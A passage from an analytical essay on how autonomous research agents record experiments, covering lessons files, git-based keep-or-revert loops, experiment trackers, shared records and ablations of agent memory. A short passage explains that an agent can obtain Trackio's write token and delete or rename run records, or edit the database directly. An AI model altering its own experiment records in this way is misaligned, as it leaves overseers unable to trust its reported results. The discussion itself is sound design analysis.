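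AutoSci also checks each page before adding it to memory. A program checks the form, including required fields, valid statuses and links that work in both directions. A separate reviewing agent checks whether the evidence supports the content and whether the content agrees with what is already stored. The page then passes, passes with a warning, or goes into quarantine until someone resolves the problem. The check on form is reliable because it is mechanical, but catching a well-formatted false claim depends on the reviewing agent, which can be wrong.

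Qian and colleagues ran AutoSci on two projects, each lasting about a day. One produced a paper on speeding up GPU code, which an automated reviewing service scored 6.3 out of 10. The other, on drug discovery, scored 5.8. Its central premise failed, and the system planned a follow-up by combining the negative result with an idea it had set aside earlier. This is a good use of a record of failures, but they did not run AutoSci without its memory, so we can't tell how much the memory contributed.

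In *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant that runs on the user's own computer, each notebook entry is a hypothesis, method, observation, decision or note, and can have a confidence level. Links between entries record whether evidence supports a hypothesis, and the latest non-neutral link sets the hypothesis's status. The status is easy to read at a glance, but one noisy run could overturn several careful ones. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) has materials science agents explicitly track hypotheses, tests, evidence and beliefs, and finds that more capable models make deeper use of this structure. A schema may therefore be worth using with a strong model even if it only clutters a weaker model's notes.

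Notes on mathematical work can be looser than notes on experiments. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, had a team of agents translate a theorem from physics into a form that a computer can check. The agents kept about 450 Markdown files, named by task and date, of which roughly 15 recorded errors and counterexamples. A counterexample to a precisely stated claim stays valid, but a finding such as "Mixup hurts" is only true of a particular model and dataset, so every entry in an experimental log needs more context.

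### Three questions

*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler format. Its system, ReASearch, has an agent improve a prompt, a program or a training script through repeated tests. The agent records what worked, what did not and what to try next in `lessons.md`. When the context grows past 90,000 tokens, the harness compacts it and inserts the lessons into the new context.

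Unlike Safdar and Saadeldin, Li and colleagues also ran the system with its memory removed.

| Task | Before optimization | Without memory | With memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 46.00% | 49.33% | 52.00% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 35.56% | 48.15% | 53.33% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | not applicable | 39.2% | 50.0% |

On the first two tasks, the agent was writing a prompt for another model. Memory accounts for 45% of the total gain on AIME and 29% on Terminal-Bench. The AIME result is weak, because 2.67 points is less than one problem on a 30-problem test. The ARC-AGI-2 result is stronger, because 10.8 points is 13 of 120 puzzles. Removing the agent's ability to run Python lowered the ARC-AGI-2 score more than removing memory did, to 32.5%. On a geometry problem about spreading points in a square, removing memory worsened the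 result by roughly 9% with 11 points and 20% with 15, so memory may matter more on harder versions of a task.

The version without memory lacked both the lessons file and the search tree, a structured view of which attempts led to which, so the scores don't show how much the lessons alone contributed. Li and colleagues also tested ReASearch on model-training tasks, which are closer to AI research, but they report no memory ablation for them.

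In several prompt-writing experiments, the three simple questions did about as well as richer instructions tailored to each task, and sometimes about 1% better. The richer instructions could hurt results because they encouraged rigid or noisy summaries.

This is compatible with Safdar and Saadeldin's experience with their template, because they compared a template with none, while Li and colleagues compared a simple format with a detailed one. The two files also have different purposes. In ReASearch, the harness separately shows the agent a table of its last 20 experiments, with the result, status and description of each, so the lessons file needs only the conclusions. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had an experiment tracker for its training curves, but only its log held the reasons for each change. A short format probably works best when software already records the details.

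ReASearch's harness also adds a warning to the agent's prompt after three evaluations without improvement, and again after seven. This might have helped the agent that kept writing "pivot", because the warning would not have depended on the agent's initiative.

Lessons can carry over to a new run. Li and colleagues gave a fresh agent a file of lessons from an earlier attempt at training a small language model. The earlier run had reached a score of 0.969, where lower is better. The new run started at 0.977 instead of about 0.998, so it began with about 70% of the improvement. They take this as a sign that the file contains reusable knowledge. But the lessons file they publish for this task opens with the full best configuration, so the new agent may mostly have copied the settings.

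The published files also show how a short lesson can mislead an agent into avoiding a useful method. In the file for a 100-class image task, one lesson is to avoid EMA, which averages a model's weights over the course of training, because of a bug. Elsewhere in the paper, an agent on the same task traces the bug to statistics the averaging had left out, fixes it and gains 0.47 points.

The same file contains a warning that adding more than "7 pitfall bullets" always hurts, which makes no sense for image classification. The warning presumably came from a different task, in which the agent was writing a prompt for school mathematics problems, because it closely matches a lesson from that task. In the image file, the agent then extended the "pitfall saturation" idea to data augmentation. Recording the task and model behind each lesson would have given the agent a reason to leave this one out.

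## Git history as a record of what was tried

An agent that reads "avoid EMA because of a bug" in its notes can't examine the bug unless the code that contained it was kept. Most projects use git to keep that code. Because git stores the code itself, its record can't misdescribe an experiment the way a summary can.

A commit is a saved snapshot of the project, with a short message, a time, an author and a link to the previous commit, called its parent. Each commit is identified by a hash, usually shortened to something like `b72d1e4`. A branch is a named line of commits, stored as a label on the latest one and traced back through the parent links. A diff lists the lines that differ between two commits.

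Git has two ways to undo a commit, and people call both "reverting". `git revert` adds a new commit that reverses the change, so both commits stay in the history. `git reset` moves the branch label back to an earlier commit, so the undone commit no longer appears in the branch's history.

### The autoresearch loop

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a research loop built on git. The human writes the agent's instructions in `program.md`, and the agent edits only `train.py`, which contains a small language model and its training code. `prepare.py` handles the data and scoring and stays fixed. The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts unseen text (lower is better). Each run trains for five minutes on one GPU, so the agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

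The loop goes like this:

1. The agent edits `train.py` to try an idea.
2. It commits the edit.
3. It runs the training and reads the score.
4. It adds a row to `results.tsv`, a table with columns for the commit, score, memory use, status and a short description.
5. If the score improved, the agent keeps the commit and builds on it. Otherwise it moves the branch back to the previous best version.

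The agent commits before each run, so each row can point to the exact code that produced its score. If it committed only after a success, the code of a failed run would exist only as uncommitted edits, which the agent would overwrite when it tried the next idea.

A human starts a new session by asking the agent to look at `program.md`. The agent then reads the current code, which is the best version so far. The results table and git history are also on disk, but the agent needs a reason to open them. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a version of this loop. In its standard setup, the agent reads the two code files, starts a clean branch with no earlier history and measures a baseline. That suits an experiment with separate runs, but a long project that resumed this way would keep its best code and very little of what the agent had learned.

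### One failed experiment

Suppose, to invent an example, that the baseline scores 0.991 and the agent tries a deeper network, with 12 layers instead of 8. It commits the edit as `b72d1e4`. The larger model gets through fewer training steps in five minutes and scores 1.004, so the agent adds a row to the table and moves the branch back. It then tries a smaller batch, which scores 0.986, and keeps it. The results table now looks like this:

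| commit | val_bpb | memory_gb | status | description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1f03c9 | 0.991 | 44.0 | keep | baseline |
| b72d1e4 | 1.004 | 61.5 | discard | depth 8 to 12 |
| c90e77a | 0.986 | 44.0 | keep | halve batch size |

The branch is shorter:

```
c90e77a  halve batch size
a1f03c9  baseline
```

An agent that reads only the branch can't tell whether an earlier session tried a deeper network and rejected it, or never thought of it. Anyone with the hash can still open commit `b72d1e4` for a while. But a fresh clone normally leaves out abandoned commits, and by default git deletes them after a month or so, leaving only the row as a record of the attempt.

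The row can also be lost. If git tracks both the table and the code, a full reset restores the old table and removes the row along with the experiment. So the table has to stay outside git, where nothing stops a later session from overwriting it.

The row also doesn't include the reason for the failure, only the change, "depth 8 to 12". The deeper network ran out of time, which would be a good reason to try it again with a longer budget. To keep this kind of information, Bertran and colleagues have their agent write its reasoning in a separate numbered file for each iteration, before it decides whether to keep the commit. These files amount to a research log.

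### What a diff leaves out

Git is an excellent record of the commits that stay on the branch. The agent can restore any earlier version exactly, see the order of the changes and compare the code that produced two scores line by line. Karpathy limits the agent to one file partly to keep these diffs easy to review.

A diff shows what changed but not why. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026) proposes storing the agent's session and linking it to the commit. In its example, an engineer interrupts an agent that is writing code to resend failed messages. The engineer rules out a fixed delay between attempts because all the retries would hit the receiving system at once as it recovered. The diff shows only the method the agent used instead. With the session stored, an agent that later considers a fixed delay can retrieve the engineer's objection by reading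 about 1,500 tokens.

The commit message is an easier place to record the reason for a change, provided the agent writes something more informative than "Update train.py". Safdar and Saadeldin had their agent put the hypothesis identifier in every message, so each accepted commit could be traced to a full log entry.

A good commit message can be short. Bertran and colleagues had one agent condense a successful training strategy into at most 32 tokens, then gave a fresh agent only that text and the training data. For 38 of 41 strategies, the rebuilt model scored no more than 5% worse than the original. But the first agent had the full logs and up to four rounds of checking, far more than typically goes into a commit message. The test also covered only strategies that had worked, and the reason for a failure may be harder to compress.

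### Keeping only improvements

Keep-or-revert is a greedy search, so it takes any immediate gain and never accepts a loss that could lead to a larger gain. Suppose the 12-layer network would score 0.980 with half the learning rate. An agent making one change at a time would first have to accept a score of 1.004, which it would revert under the rule. It could change both settings at once, but it would need a reason to try that.

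The rule also makes the research look more successful than it was. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, reproduces a chart from the repository with 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15, so the branch shows less than a fifth of the work. The article describes the rest as "correctly discarded", but one five-minute run of each can't establish that discarding them was correct.

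The branch also doesn't show which of the 15 commits were real improvements. If the 83 versions differed only by noise, the second run would have a one in two chance of beating the first, the third a one in three chance of being the best yet, and so on. The rule would keep 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/83 runs on average, or about five, including the baseline. Fifteen is too many for noise alone to explain, but a few could easily be luck. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha reports that Karpathy found some gains from one session did not replicate in the next.

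The missing failures may not explain why the search is narrow, because an agent can search narrowly even when it sees its failures. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose 14 settings of the autoresearch training script and showed it every earlier trial, good and bad. With the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, the agent settled early on a small region. Its average step between trials was about a seventh as large as that of TPE, a standard statistical optimizer.

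| Method | Best score (average of three runs) |
| --- | --- |
| Starting settings | about 0.991 |
| Agent choosing 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing the code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 |
| Agent editing the code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |

The agent with the complete record did worse than random search. Letting the agent edit the code and using a stronger model both helped a lot, so the model's proposals are probably at least as much of a problem as the information missing from the history.

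### Branches and archives

A research loop can keep a record of its failed attempts without building on all of them. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) starts several candidates from the same best version, each in its own git worktree (a separate working copy of the repository), and picks a new best version only after every trial in the round has finished. The search is still greedy, but its output includes the variants' code and a report listing the dead ends.

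In *Épi*, the agent can start a new branch from any earlier commit, so it could go on tuning the 12-layer network while the main line continued with 8 layers. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses an archive instead. Every commit triggers the official evaluation and is archived with its result, even if the evaluation fails. The agent can reopen any earlier program and continue from there. When the agent's context is nearly full, a successor takes over with the current program and the archive, but without the conversation. *XScientist* (2026) also keeps failed branches and records each research step by type.

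There is little evidence yet that this produces better models. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou et al., 2026) tested agents using the same underlying model on 15 medical prediction tasks. OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored 0.517 on its own and 0.518 with autoresearch's keep-or-revert rule, so the rule made essentially no difference. AIDE, which searches a tree of solutions, scored 0.474, but it differs from Codex in much more than its branching, so its lower score is weak evidence against branches.

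Recording a failure also doesn't ensure that the next agent will use it. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), the agent must mark each stored failure record as adopted or rejected, and give a reason, before it starts a new attempt. *GitOfThoughts* (2026), which stores an agent's reasoning in git, found that this kind of memory did not improve accuracy on new problems.

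Karpathy wants to go further, and Fortune (2026) reports that he aims to imitate a research community instead of a single PhD student. Git may need adapting for that. According to The AI Daily Brief, Karpathy points out that GitHub assumes one master branch. A software team normally merges its side branches back soon, while a group of research agents may need to keep dozens of them open.

### Agora

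*Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tried a shared git record with 13 coding agents at NVIDIA, running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. The agents had no assigned tasks or central planner. In nearly 12 days they published all but four of the record's 1,703 contributions. Whenever a session ended, a script started a new one with a short prompt, a two-page brief and access to the record.

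The workers had to set the weights of a language model with 119.6 million parameters without training it. They could use 141 other trained models, the donors, but none had matching dimensions. The score was again bits per byte, on a fixed set of 200 texts.

Every contribution is a commit with a description, one or more tags, links to its parents and, if the worker ran something, a score. The main tags are result, insight, hypothesis, verification and report. A result includes the full code, while a hypothesis can be text alone. Workers usually gave the parent's score, the one change they had made, the range they had predicted, the measured result and ideas for others to follow up. Safdar and Saadeldin's template did not include a predicted range. The server keeps every commit it accepts, so a failed experiment stays in the graph as a side branch.

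#### Choosing a parent

A worker began each session by running `agora analyze`, which summarizes the record by listing the best scores, the contributions that others have built on most, promising results with few or no successors, and claims that nobody has checked. The worker picked a parent from these, checked out that exact commit and made one change.

In practice, most of the work followed a single line of leaders. By May 2, more than a third of all activity belonged to one cluster of similar ideas, and progress had stalled. Zhang and colleagues then added a ranking that rewards neglected work:

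```
U = 100·Q + C·√( ln(N+1) / (n+1) ) + 100·D / √(1+ρ)
```

Q is the contribution's percentile by score, from 0 to 1. N is the number of follow-on contributions in the project, n is the number that build on this one, and ρ is the number of others with nearly the same description. By default, C is 15 and D is 0.5.

In a project with 1,000 follow-on contributions, a leader with Q = 1 that has 200 descendants and 50 near-duplicates scores 100 + 2.8 + 7.0, or about 110. An untouched, unique result at the 30th percentile ranks higher, with 30 + 39.4 + 50, or about 119. The scoring strongly favors neglected work, although `analyze` also has a separate slot for refining the leaders.

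On the same day, Zhang and colleagues gave eight of the workers a new prompt that told them to look beyond the largest cluster if it held over 30% of activity. The next day, 86% of those workers' descriptions mentioned the new views, up from under 1%. Within about three hours of the restart, one worker had found a useful edit to a part of the model that others had mostly ignored, and another had added it to the leading version, reaching a new best score of 1.9028. The ranking and the prompt changed together, so Zhang and colleagues can't separate the two effects. The diagnosis also depended on how similar two descriptions had to be to count as one idea. At Agora's default threshold, the largest cluster would have held about 8% of activity.

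#### How the workers recorded failures

In the first scored attempt, a worker copied pieces of donor models into the target and got 4.68, worse than the 3.39 from random weights. The worker published the negative result with an explanation, then tried a different approach half an hour later and got 2.52.

Of the 1,124 scored contributions, 232 set a new best. A keep-or-revert loop would have dropped the other 892 from its branch, though some of those only checked earlier results. Zhang and colleagues report that later workers cited the failures when choosing what to do.

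The failures were recorded but hard to find. Only 60 contributions have a tag that marks a negative or null result, and workers began using the explicit negative-result tag only after they were asked, in the May 2 prompt, to explain every failed idea. A worker who searched by tag would have missed most of the failures. Workers also still repeated one another's work. Different accounts posted identical scores in 523 pairs of contributions, 76% of them within an hour of each other, although some of these were deliberate checks.

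#### What the run found

The best version scored 1.899, which closes 62% of the gap between random weights and a conventionally trained model of similar size. It builds the new model from the donors' next-token predictions instead of copying their weights. Its ancestry contains 145 commits from 15 accounts, and 115 of the 144 parent links connect commits from different accounts. This is good evidence of coherence across sessions, since agents with no shared conversation kept extending the same work.

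The evidence that the shared record sped up discovery is weaker. The first 18 scored contributions, published over about 13 hours, produced 98% of the improvement, and the remaining 1,106 lowered the score by another 0.03. One account reached 2.13, about 85% of the way to the final score, less than 90 minutes after its first attempt. A single agent with an ordinary log might have done the same. The last recorded improvement was 0.0000003 bits per byte, far smaller than the change of about 0.001 that can result from running the same code on a different type of GPU.

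Workers also posted 165 verifications of 95 contributions, and none reported a failure. The same code gives an identical score on the same hardware, so these checks mainly confirm that the workers reported their scores honestly. They don't test whether a gain would hold on other texts. If a worker failed to reproduce a result and didn't post about it, the failure would not appear in the record.

#### What the run did not isolate

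Zhang and colleagues ran no matched comparison, such as 13 workers with the same computing budget and no shared record, and they say that measuring the effect on discovery would require one. Workers could also learn from one another outside Git. Eight of them ran on one machine and could see one another's processes, and several, including the one that wrote the winning version, chose experiments after looking at what their neighbors were running. Humans also intervened during the run, and one of three sessions that a researcher started by hand contributed a commit to the winning version's ancestry.

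The commits preserve the code for each result, but the run left no fixed versions of the software packages, donor models or evaluation texts needed to run it again. The git history also contains 45 commits that are missing from the searchable index, so a worker relying on `analyze` would not have seen them. Most were duplicates or early posts that had been removed, but they show how much the workers depended on the index. The index is a database built on top of git, and a plain database with the same fields and a copy of the code might have served them just as well.

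## Experiment trackers and shared run records

Machine learning teams already keep their results in databases called experiment trackers. A tracker collects a run record from each training job and lets people search, plot and compare the records. MLflow, Weights & Biases (W&B) and Hugging Face's Trackio have added interfaces that let agents do the same.

### What a tracker stores

In MLflow, a run is one execution of a program such as `train.py`. Its record holds the settings, metrics, start and end times, and artifacts such as the trained weights. Databricks' *The Run object* lists the record's fields, including a unique run ID and a status (scheduled, running, finished, failed or killed). An agent that takes over in the middle of a six-day job can check the status to see whether the job is still running.

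Trackio keeps each project in a single database file. According to Hugging Face's *Storage Schema and Direct Queries*, the file has tables for metrics, settings, hardware measurements, alerts and artifacts. Each saved version of an artifact can include the ID of the run that produced it. An agent can therefore trace a checkpoint to its run and settings if the training script registered the checkpoint with Trackio.

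Much of a run record depends on what the script logs. W&B's *Overview* of logging explains that W&B captures hardware use and console output automatically. With code saving turned on, it also captures the latest git commit, uncommitted changes and a list of software packages. The script must log settings and metrics itself, so a random seed it never passes to W&B won't appear among the settings.

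W&B also summarizes each metric by its last value unless the script sets another summary. Suppose a model's accuracy peaks at 83.4% and ends at 82.1%. An agent that ranks runs by their summaries will see 82.1%, which is misleading if the project keeps each run's best checkpoint.

Trackio's tables have no field for why someone started a run or what they concluded from it. An agent can put either in the settings, which accept any entry, or in a Markdown report attached to the run, but nothing requires it to.

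### How an agent queries a tracker

An agent can query Trackio from the command line. Hugging Face's *CLI Commands* recommends these commands for agents that run experiments on their own. For example, an agent looking into a loss spike near step 1,400 could run:

```
trackio get snapshot --project "warmup" --run "w2000_s2" --around 1400 --window 5 --json
```

The command returns every metric logged between steps 1,395 and 1,405, so the agent doesn't have to load the whole training history into its context. For questions that the built-in commands don't cover, the agent can write its own SQL query, though Trackio accepts only queries that read data.

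The other route is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents call outside tools. W&B offers an MCP server with tools for common questions about runs:

| Question | Tool |
| --- | --- |
| Which five runs had the highest accuracy? | `query_wandb_tool` |
| How did the loss change during this run? | `get_run_history_tool` |
| What changed between these two runs? | `compare_runs_tool` |
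| Is this run overfitting? | `diagnose_run_tool` |

The comparison tool returns the differences in settings and metrics between two runs, so the agent doesn't have to fetch both records and compare them itself. Another tool lets the agent save its analysis to W&B as a report.

MLflow labels its MCP server experimental. Its documentation gives details only for the tools that handle traces, which are logs of what a language-model application did, but the server can also give an agent access to experiments and runs. All of this is product documentation, so it shows what an agent can look up but not whether agents do better research as a result.

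Some of these interfaces also let an agent change the record. Hugging Face's *Trackio as an API and MCP Server* lists twelve tools for reading and three that require a write token, for deleting, renaming and syncing runs. On a local machine, Trackio prints the token in the terminal when someone opens the dashboard, so an agent that opens the dashboard can read the token. An agent with an unrestricted shell could also edit the database file directly. *RSI-Master* (2026), a system in which agents improve models, instead records every experiment and its links to earlier ones in an append-only store.

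### Measured results and written notes

A tracker records a score directly from the program that computed it, so the score doesn't depend on an agent's memory or choice of words. Automatic records also tend to be more complete, because the agent doesn't have to remember to write them. In *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026), the software that managed the experiments recorded the origin of every result across all 1,445 trials. The design requires this information for every trial, so the finding mainly confirms that the software worked.

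The score is still only as reliable as the program that computes it. If an agent writes its own evaluation code and accidentally tests the model on its training images, the tracker will store an inflated accuracy.

A tracker can also preserve evidence that a written note would leave out. In the ten-week vision project, Safdar and Saadeldin used a tracker to log the training loss and validation accuracy after every epoch. Several times, a run's final accuracy was within noise of the best version's, but the agent rejected the run because its training curve diverged. A log entry with only the final accuracy would not have shown the divergence.

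Wrong scores in run records can still affect an agent's decisions after it has run new experiments. *ReplayLens* (2026) gave an agent the records of eight earlier trials, had it run three new experiments and then asked it to submit a final model. In one condition, the experimenters shuffled the scores among the earlier trials. This changed both the first experiment the agent ran and the model it submitted.

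An agent can't tell what it has learned from a score alone, even a correct one. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (2026) says that trackers such as MLflow preserve the lineage of an experiment, "but lineage alone does not establish what an experiment supports." In the warmup project, a tracker would hold the losses of 3.10 and 3.12, but the agent would have to record somewhere else whether it was testing for lower loss or for fewer spikes.

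*A Research Notebook Your Coding Agent Can Use* proposes a folder of Markdown files that record why each experimental condition exists, what the researcher expected before the run, why an anomaly matters and which claim the result can support. These notes capture reasoning that a tracker leaves out, but they are a less reliable record of the run itself, since an agent can copy a number wrongly or describe the run it meant to start instead of the one it started.

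### Joining a note to its run

Putting the run's identifier in the note lets an agent check one against the other. Here is an invented note for the second warmup run in the earlier progress file:

```
Warmup 2000, seed 2 (run w2000_s2)
Why:     baseline spiked in 2 of 3 seeds
Expect:  no spike, loss 3.08 to 3.12
Result:  no spike, loss 3.10
```

And here is the run record:

```
run:       w2000_s2
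status:    finished
settings:  warmup 2000, seed 1, batch size 256
loss:      3.10 at step 20000
commit:    7d20be4
```

The note is for seed 2, but the run used seed 1. The agent probably copied the first run's command and forgot to change the seed, so it ran the same experiment twice. At the baseline's spike rate, one clean seed would occur by chance about one time in three, and two clean seeds about one time in nine, so an agent with only the note would overestimate the evidence. An agent with only the run record would see two identical runs and not know that one was a mistake.

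A note should cite a run by an identifier that never changes. MLflow gives each run a unique ID as well as a name, and if a note cites only the name, readers may be unable to find the run after someone renames it.

The notebook essay extends the chain to papers, so that an agent can trace a sentence in a draft to a claim, and the claim to the jobs that support it. It also distinguishes finished jobs from processed ones. A job is processed only after the agent has checked the output and saved the result in the notebook, which a tracker's "finished" status doesn't show. If a session ends before its job does, the next agent needs a list of processed jobs to notice that nobody has looked at the result.

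### Ten agents with one record

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a shared run record, in which a team of agents ran first with the record and then without it.

The main task was Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge to train a good language model. The code and compressed model must fit in 16 MB, and training and evaluation may each take up to ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs. The score is again bits per byte, where lower is better. The agents started from a public recipe that scored 1.0810.

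Ten agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, each specialized in one part of the recipe, such as the architecture, the optimizer or the tokenizer. Their sessions were short, and each began without the conversation from earlier ones:

1. The harness builds a prompt from the record. It shows the current best trial, a leaderboard, a summary of past hypotheses and outcomes, and the ten most recent trials.
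2. The agent edits the training script, starting from the best version or an earlier one.
3. It submits the script with a one-sentence hypothesis, the number of the parent trial and the change in score it expects.
4. An evaluator that the agent can't edit runs the script and adds a row to the record.
5. The session normally ends. The agent may submit again only if the result points to a specific next edit.

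Each row combines the agent's and the evaluator's entries for a single numbered trial. The agent supplies the hypothesis and the expected change, which Safdar and Saadeldin's template lacked, and the evaluator supplies the score, status, running times and file size.

The record distinguishes between crashes, scripts that were too large and scripts that ran out of time. After a crash, the next prompt includes the error and where in the training script it occurred. The harness leaves out trials that failed because of the computing cluster, since they are not evidence against the idea.

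Trial 587 added a term to the loss during evaluation and scored 1.072431, which would have been a new best, but the submission was 2,056 bytes too large. The record kept both numbers. Trial 596 used the same idea, freed enough space elsewhere and scored 1.072251. If the record had contained only "failed", a later agent could easily have dropped the idea.

On a second task, the agents had to train an image classifier as fast as possible while keeping its average accuracy at 96% or higher. Trial 60 took 25.17 seconds but reached only 95.956%. Trial 70 shortened the warmup, took 25.15 seconds and reached 96.008%. Each accuracy was an average over ten runs on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, so trial 70 passed by 8 correct answers out of 100,000 and trial 60 missed by 44. Even if the measurements are exact, the shorter warmup may have made no real difference.

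### Taking the record away

For the ablation, Ning and colleagues ran the same ten specialists on Parameter Golf and closed three routes to the record:

- The prompt no longer included the leaderboard, the summary of past hypotheses or the recent trials.
- The agents lost the tools for reading and comparing the code of past trials.
- The harness blocked shell commands that opened the record's files.

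The last step was important because the agents could have found much of the missing information themselves if the researchers had changed only the prompt. In the run with the record, 57.9% of the shell commands whose arguments Ning and colleagues could parse were aimed at these files. Most of those commands extracted part of a table that arranges trials by parent. This suggests that the agents were looking for more of the history than the prompt gave them, although a count of commands doesn't show how they used the results.

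The agents kept the current best code, its trial number and score, and their fixed instructions and background files. The best code is itself a kind of memory, so the ablation is close to a keep-or-revert loop in which the agent sees the latest version of the code but never the results table.

### How much of the gain survived

Ning and colleagues also tested two other setups that kept the record. One had ten agents with identical instructions instead of specialist roles, and the other had a single agent responsible for the whole recipe. Each setup had 200 trials.

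| Setup | Best score | Valid improvements | Share of the specialists' gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten specialists with the record | 1.0731 | 16 | 100% |
| Ten identical agents with the record | 1.0745 | 10 | 82% |
| One agent with the record | 1.0754 | 14 | 71% |
| Ten specialists without the record | 1.0774 | 3 | 46% |

With the record, the specialists lowered the score from 1.0810 to 1.0731, a drop of 0.0079. Without it, they lowered the score to 1.0774, a drop of 0.0036, or 46% as much. So they achieved nearly half of the improvement with only the best code, the fixed instructions and the model's own knowledge.

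Losing the record did more harm than losing the specialist roles. A single agent with the record beat ten specialists without it, but it completed only 2.26 trials per hour, compared with 18.15 for the specialists. At those rates, 200 trials would take the single agent about 88 hours and the specialists about 11.

The team without the record also stopped improving after trial 75, though it ran 125 more trials. The team with the record was still improving at trial 176. One explanation is that a model's general knowledge is enough to find the obvious improvements, but finding later ones depends on knowing what happened in earlier attempts.

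Much of the difference may arise because only the list of recent trials showed how close the current best recipe was to the ten-minute evaluation limit. The fixed instructions gave the limit, but not that the starting recipe already used nearly all of it. Without the record, 61.5% of trials (123) ran over the limit, compared with 19.0% (38) with it. A single sentence in the fixed instructions about the narrow margin might have prevented many of these overruns, but Ning and colleagues did not test this.

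The ten identical agents provide some evidence that the record helped in other ways. They went over the limit in 59.0% of trials, almost as often as the specialists without the record, but they found 10 improvements, while those specialists found 3.

Surprisingly, the specialists proposed near-duplicates at the same rate, 2.0%, with or without the record. The single agent had the highest rate, at 10.1%, and 32 of its 200 trials crashed because of edits to the same group of coefficients. But the measure compares the wording of hypotheses, so it misses duplicates that are worded differently. The specialist roles probably also reduced duplication, since an optimizer specialist and a tokenizer specialist have little reason to suggest the same edit.

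Ning and colleagues report only one run of each setup. The run with the record was the first 200 trials of a 900-trial run that eventually reached 1.0722. Sixteen improvements against three is a large difference, but the trials are not independent, since one lucky early find can make several later improvements possible. Without repeated runs, nobody knows how much the results of two identical teams would differ. I trust the direction of the result more than the 46% figure.

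Other ablations gave similar results. *AutoScientists* (2026) cut all communication and shared files among six agents working on a version of Karpathy's task. The best of the six improved the score from a baseline of 0.998 to 0.9833, about 0.006 short of the full system's result and roughly 71% of its gain. Some agents found improvements, but they developed incompatible programs, and without shared files the team could not combine them. The comparison is imprecise because the isolated agents had only 50 experiments and the full system ran for longer. Yuan and colleagues also found that an agent did worse on two optimization tasks without its persistent memory.

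### Keeping the experiment itself running

A tracker records a job but doesn't keep it running. If an agent starts training inside its own session and the harness shuts that session down, the tracker may have only part of the training curve. The research agent *Épi* avoids this by handing its long jobs to a separate service called Breadboard. Huang and colleagues also use the service to store outputs and save the code and the state of every branch.

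When an Épi session ends, the agent records its findings and writes a handover note with the current state and next steps. In the next session, the agent receives relevant entries from a memory store, including lessons and dead ends, and can open the files they refer to. A different model reviews the evidence and the agent's view of its progress, and Épi saves the review for later sessions.

Breadboard also runs a fixed verifier, which applies the same rule to every branch throughout an investigation. The rule includes a minimum improvement, set before the search begins. Such a minimum would have excluded the 0.01-point gains that Safdar and Saadeldin's agent accepted.

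Épi, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6-Astra, set 120 mathematical records in a few days. Twenty are tighter numerical bounds and 100 are better constructions, nearly all of them ways to pack shapes into a container. In one, Épi fitted 34 regular pentagons with side 1 into a triangle with side 12.9756, down from 12.9814. It also proved a new case of Tuza's conjecture, which concerns how many edges one must remove from a network to eliminate its triangles.

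These are strong results for the system as a whole, but Huang and colleagues did not run Épi without its persistent storage, so we don't know how much the storage contributed. Bad notes also do less harm in this kind of mathematics, because a new session can run the verifier on a saved packing, much as Mishra-Sharma's agent could check its program against CLASS.

Huang and colleagues compared a lighter version, Épi-turbo, with OpenAI's Codex on 30 tasks that involve writing optimization programs. Both used the same model.

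| | Épi-turbo | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total score | 53.96 | 51.21 |
| Average model cost per task | $7.30 | $11.35 |
| Problem instances with the better solution | 18 | 61 |
| Median running time of the programs | 2.9 seconds | 9.3 seconds |

Épi-turbo scored 5.4% higher than Codex, mainly because the benchmark rewards fast programs, and it cost 64% as much. Codex found the better solution more often. Each system ran only once per task. Épi-turbo works in one continuous session where possible, and its median research time was about 22 minutes, so the comparison provides very little evidence about memory between sessions.

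## Finding and condensing what matters in a growing record

Even when the record is complete, either the agent or its harness has to choose the part that matters for the next experiment. Yuan and colleagues treat this choice as a function and test several versions of it. In their system, LabBook, an agent writes programs that solve optimization problems, and an automatic evaluator scores each program.

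### The history-to-context function

At step t, the agent proposes a program, x_t. The evaluator returns y_t, which consists of a score and written feedback. The history H_{t−1} is the ordered list of all earlier programs with their results. Two lines describe how any such harness gets from the history to the next program:

```
c_t = Γ(H_{t−1}; τ)
x_t ~ A(· | τ, c_t)
```

Here τ is the task description, and Γ is the function that turns the whole history into the context c_t. A is the agent, which reads the task and the context and writes the next program. The ~ sign means the model samples its output, so the same context can lead to different programs.

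Every harness has a Γ, even if its designers never wrote one down. In Karpathy's autoresearch, Γ returns little more than the best code so far. In Ning and colleagues' harness, it also returns a digest of past trials. If a harness shows the agent everything, Γ(H) = H. The notation is useful because it separates what the agent sees from how well the agent uses that information, so researchers can change Γ and keep the model the same.

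### How LabBook chooses

LabBook has two stores. The log contains every program with its full evaluation, and the agent can read it but not change it. The notebook is a single document in free text, which the agent rewrites at every step. One iteration goes like this:

1. The harness fills the context with the latest program and its evaluation, the current notebook, and the best score so far with the number of the iteration that first reached it.
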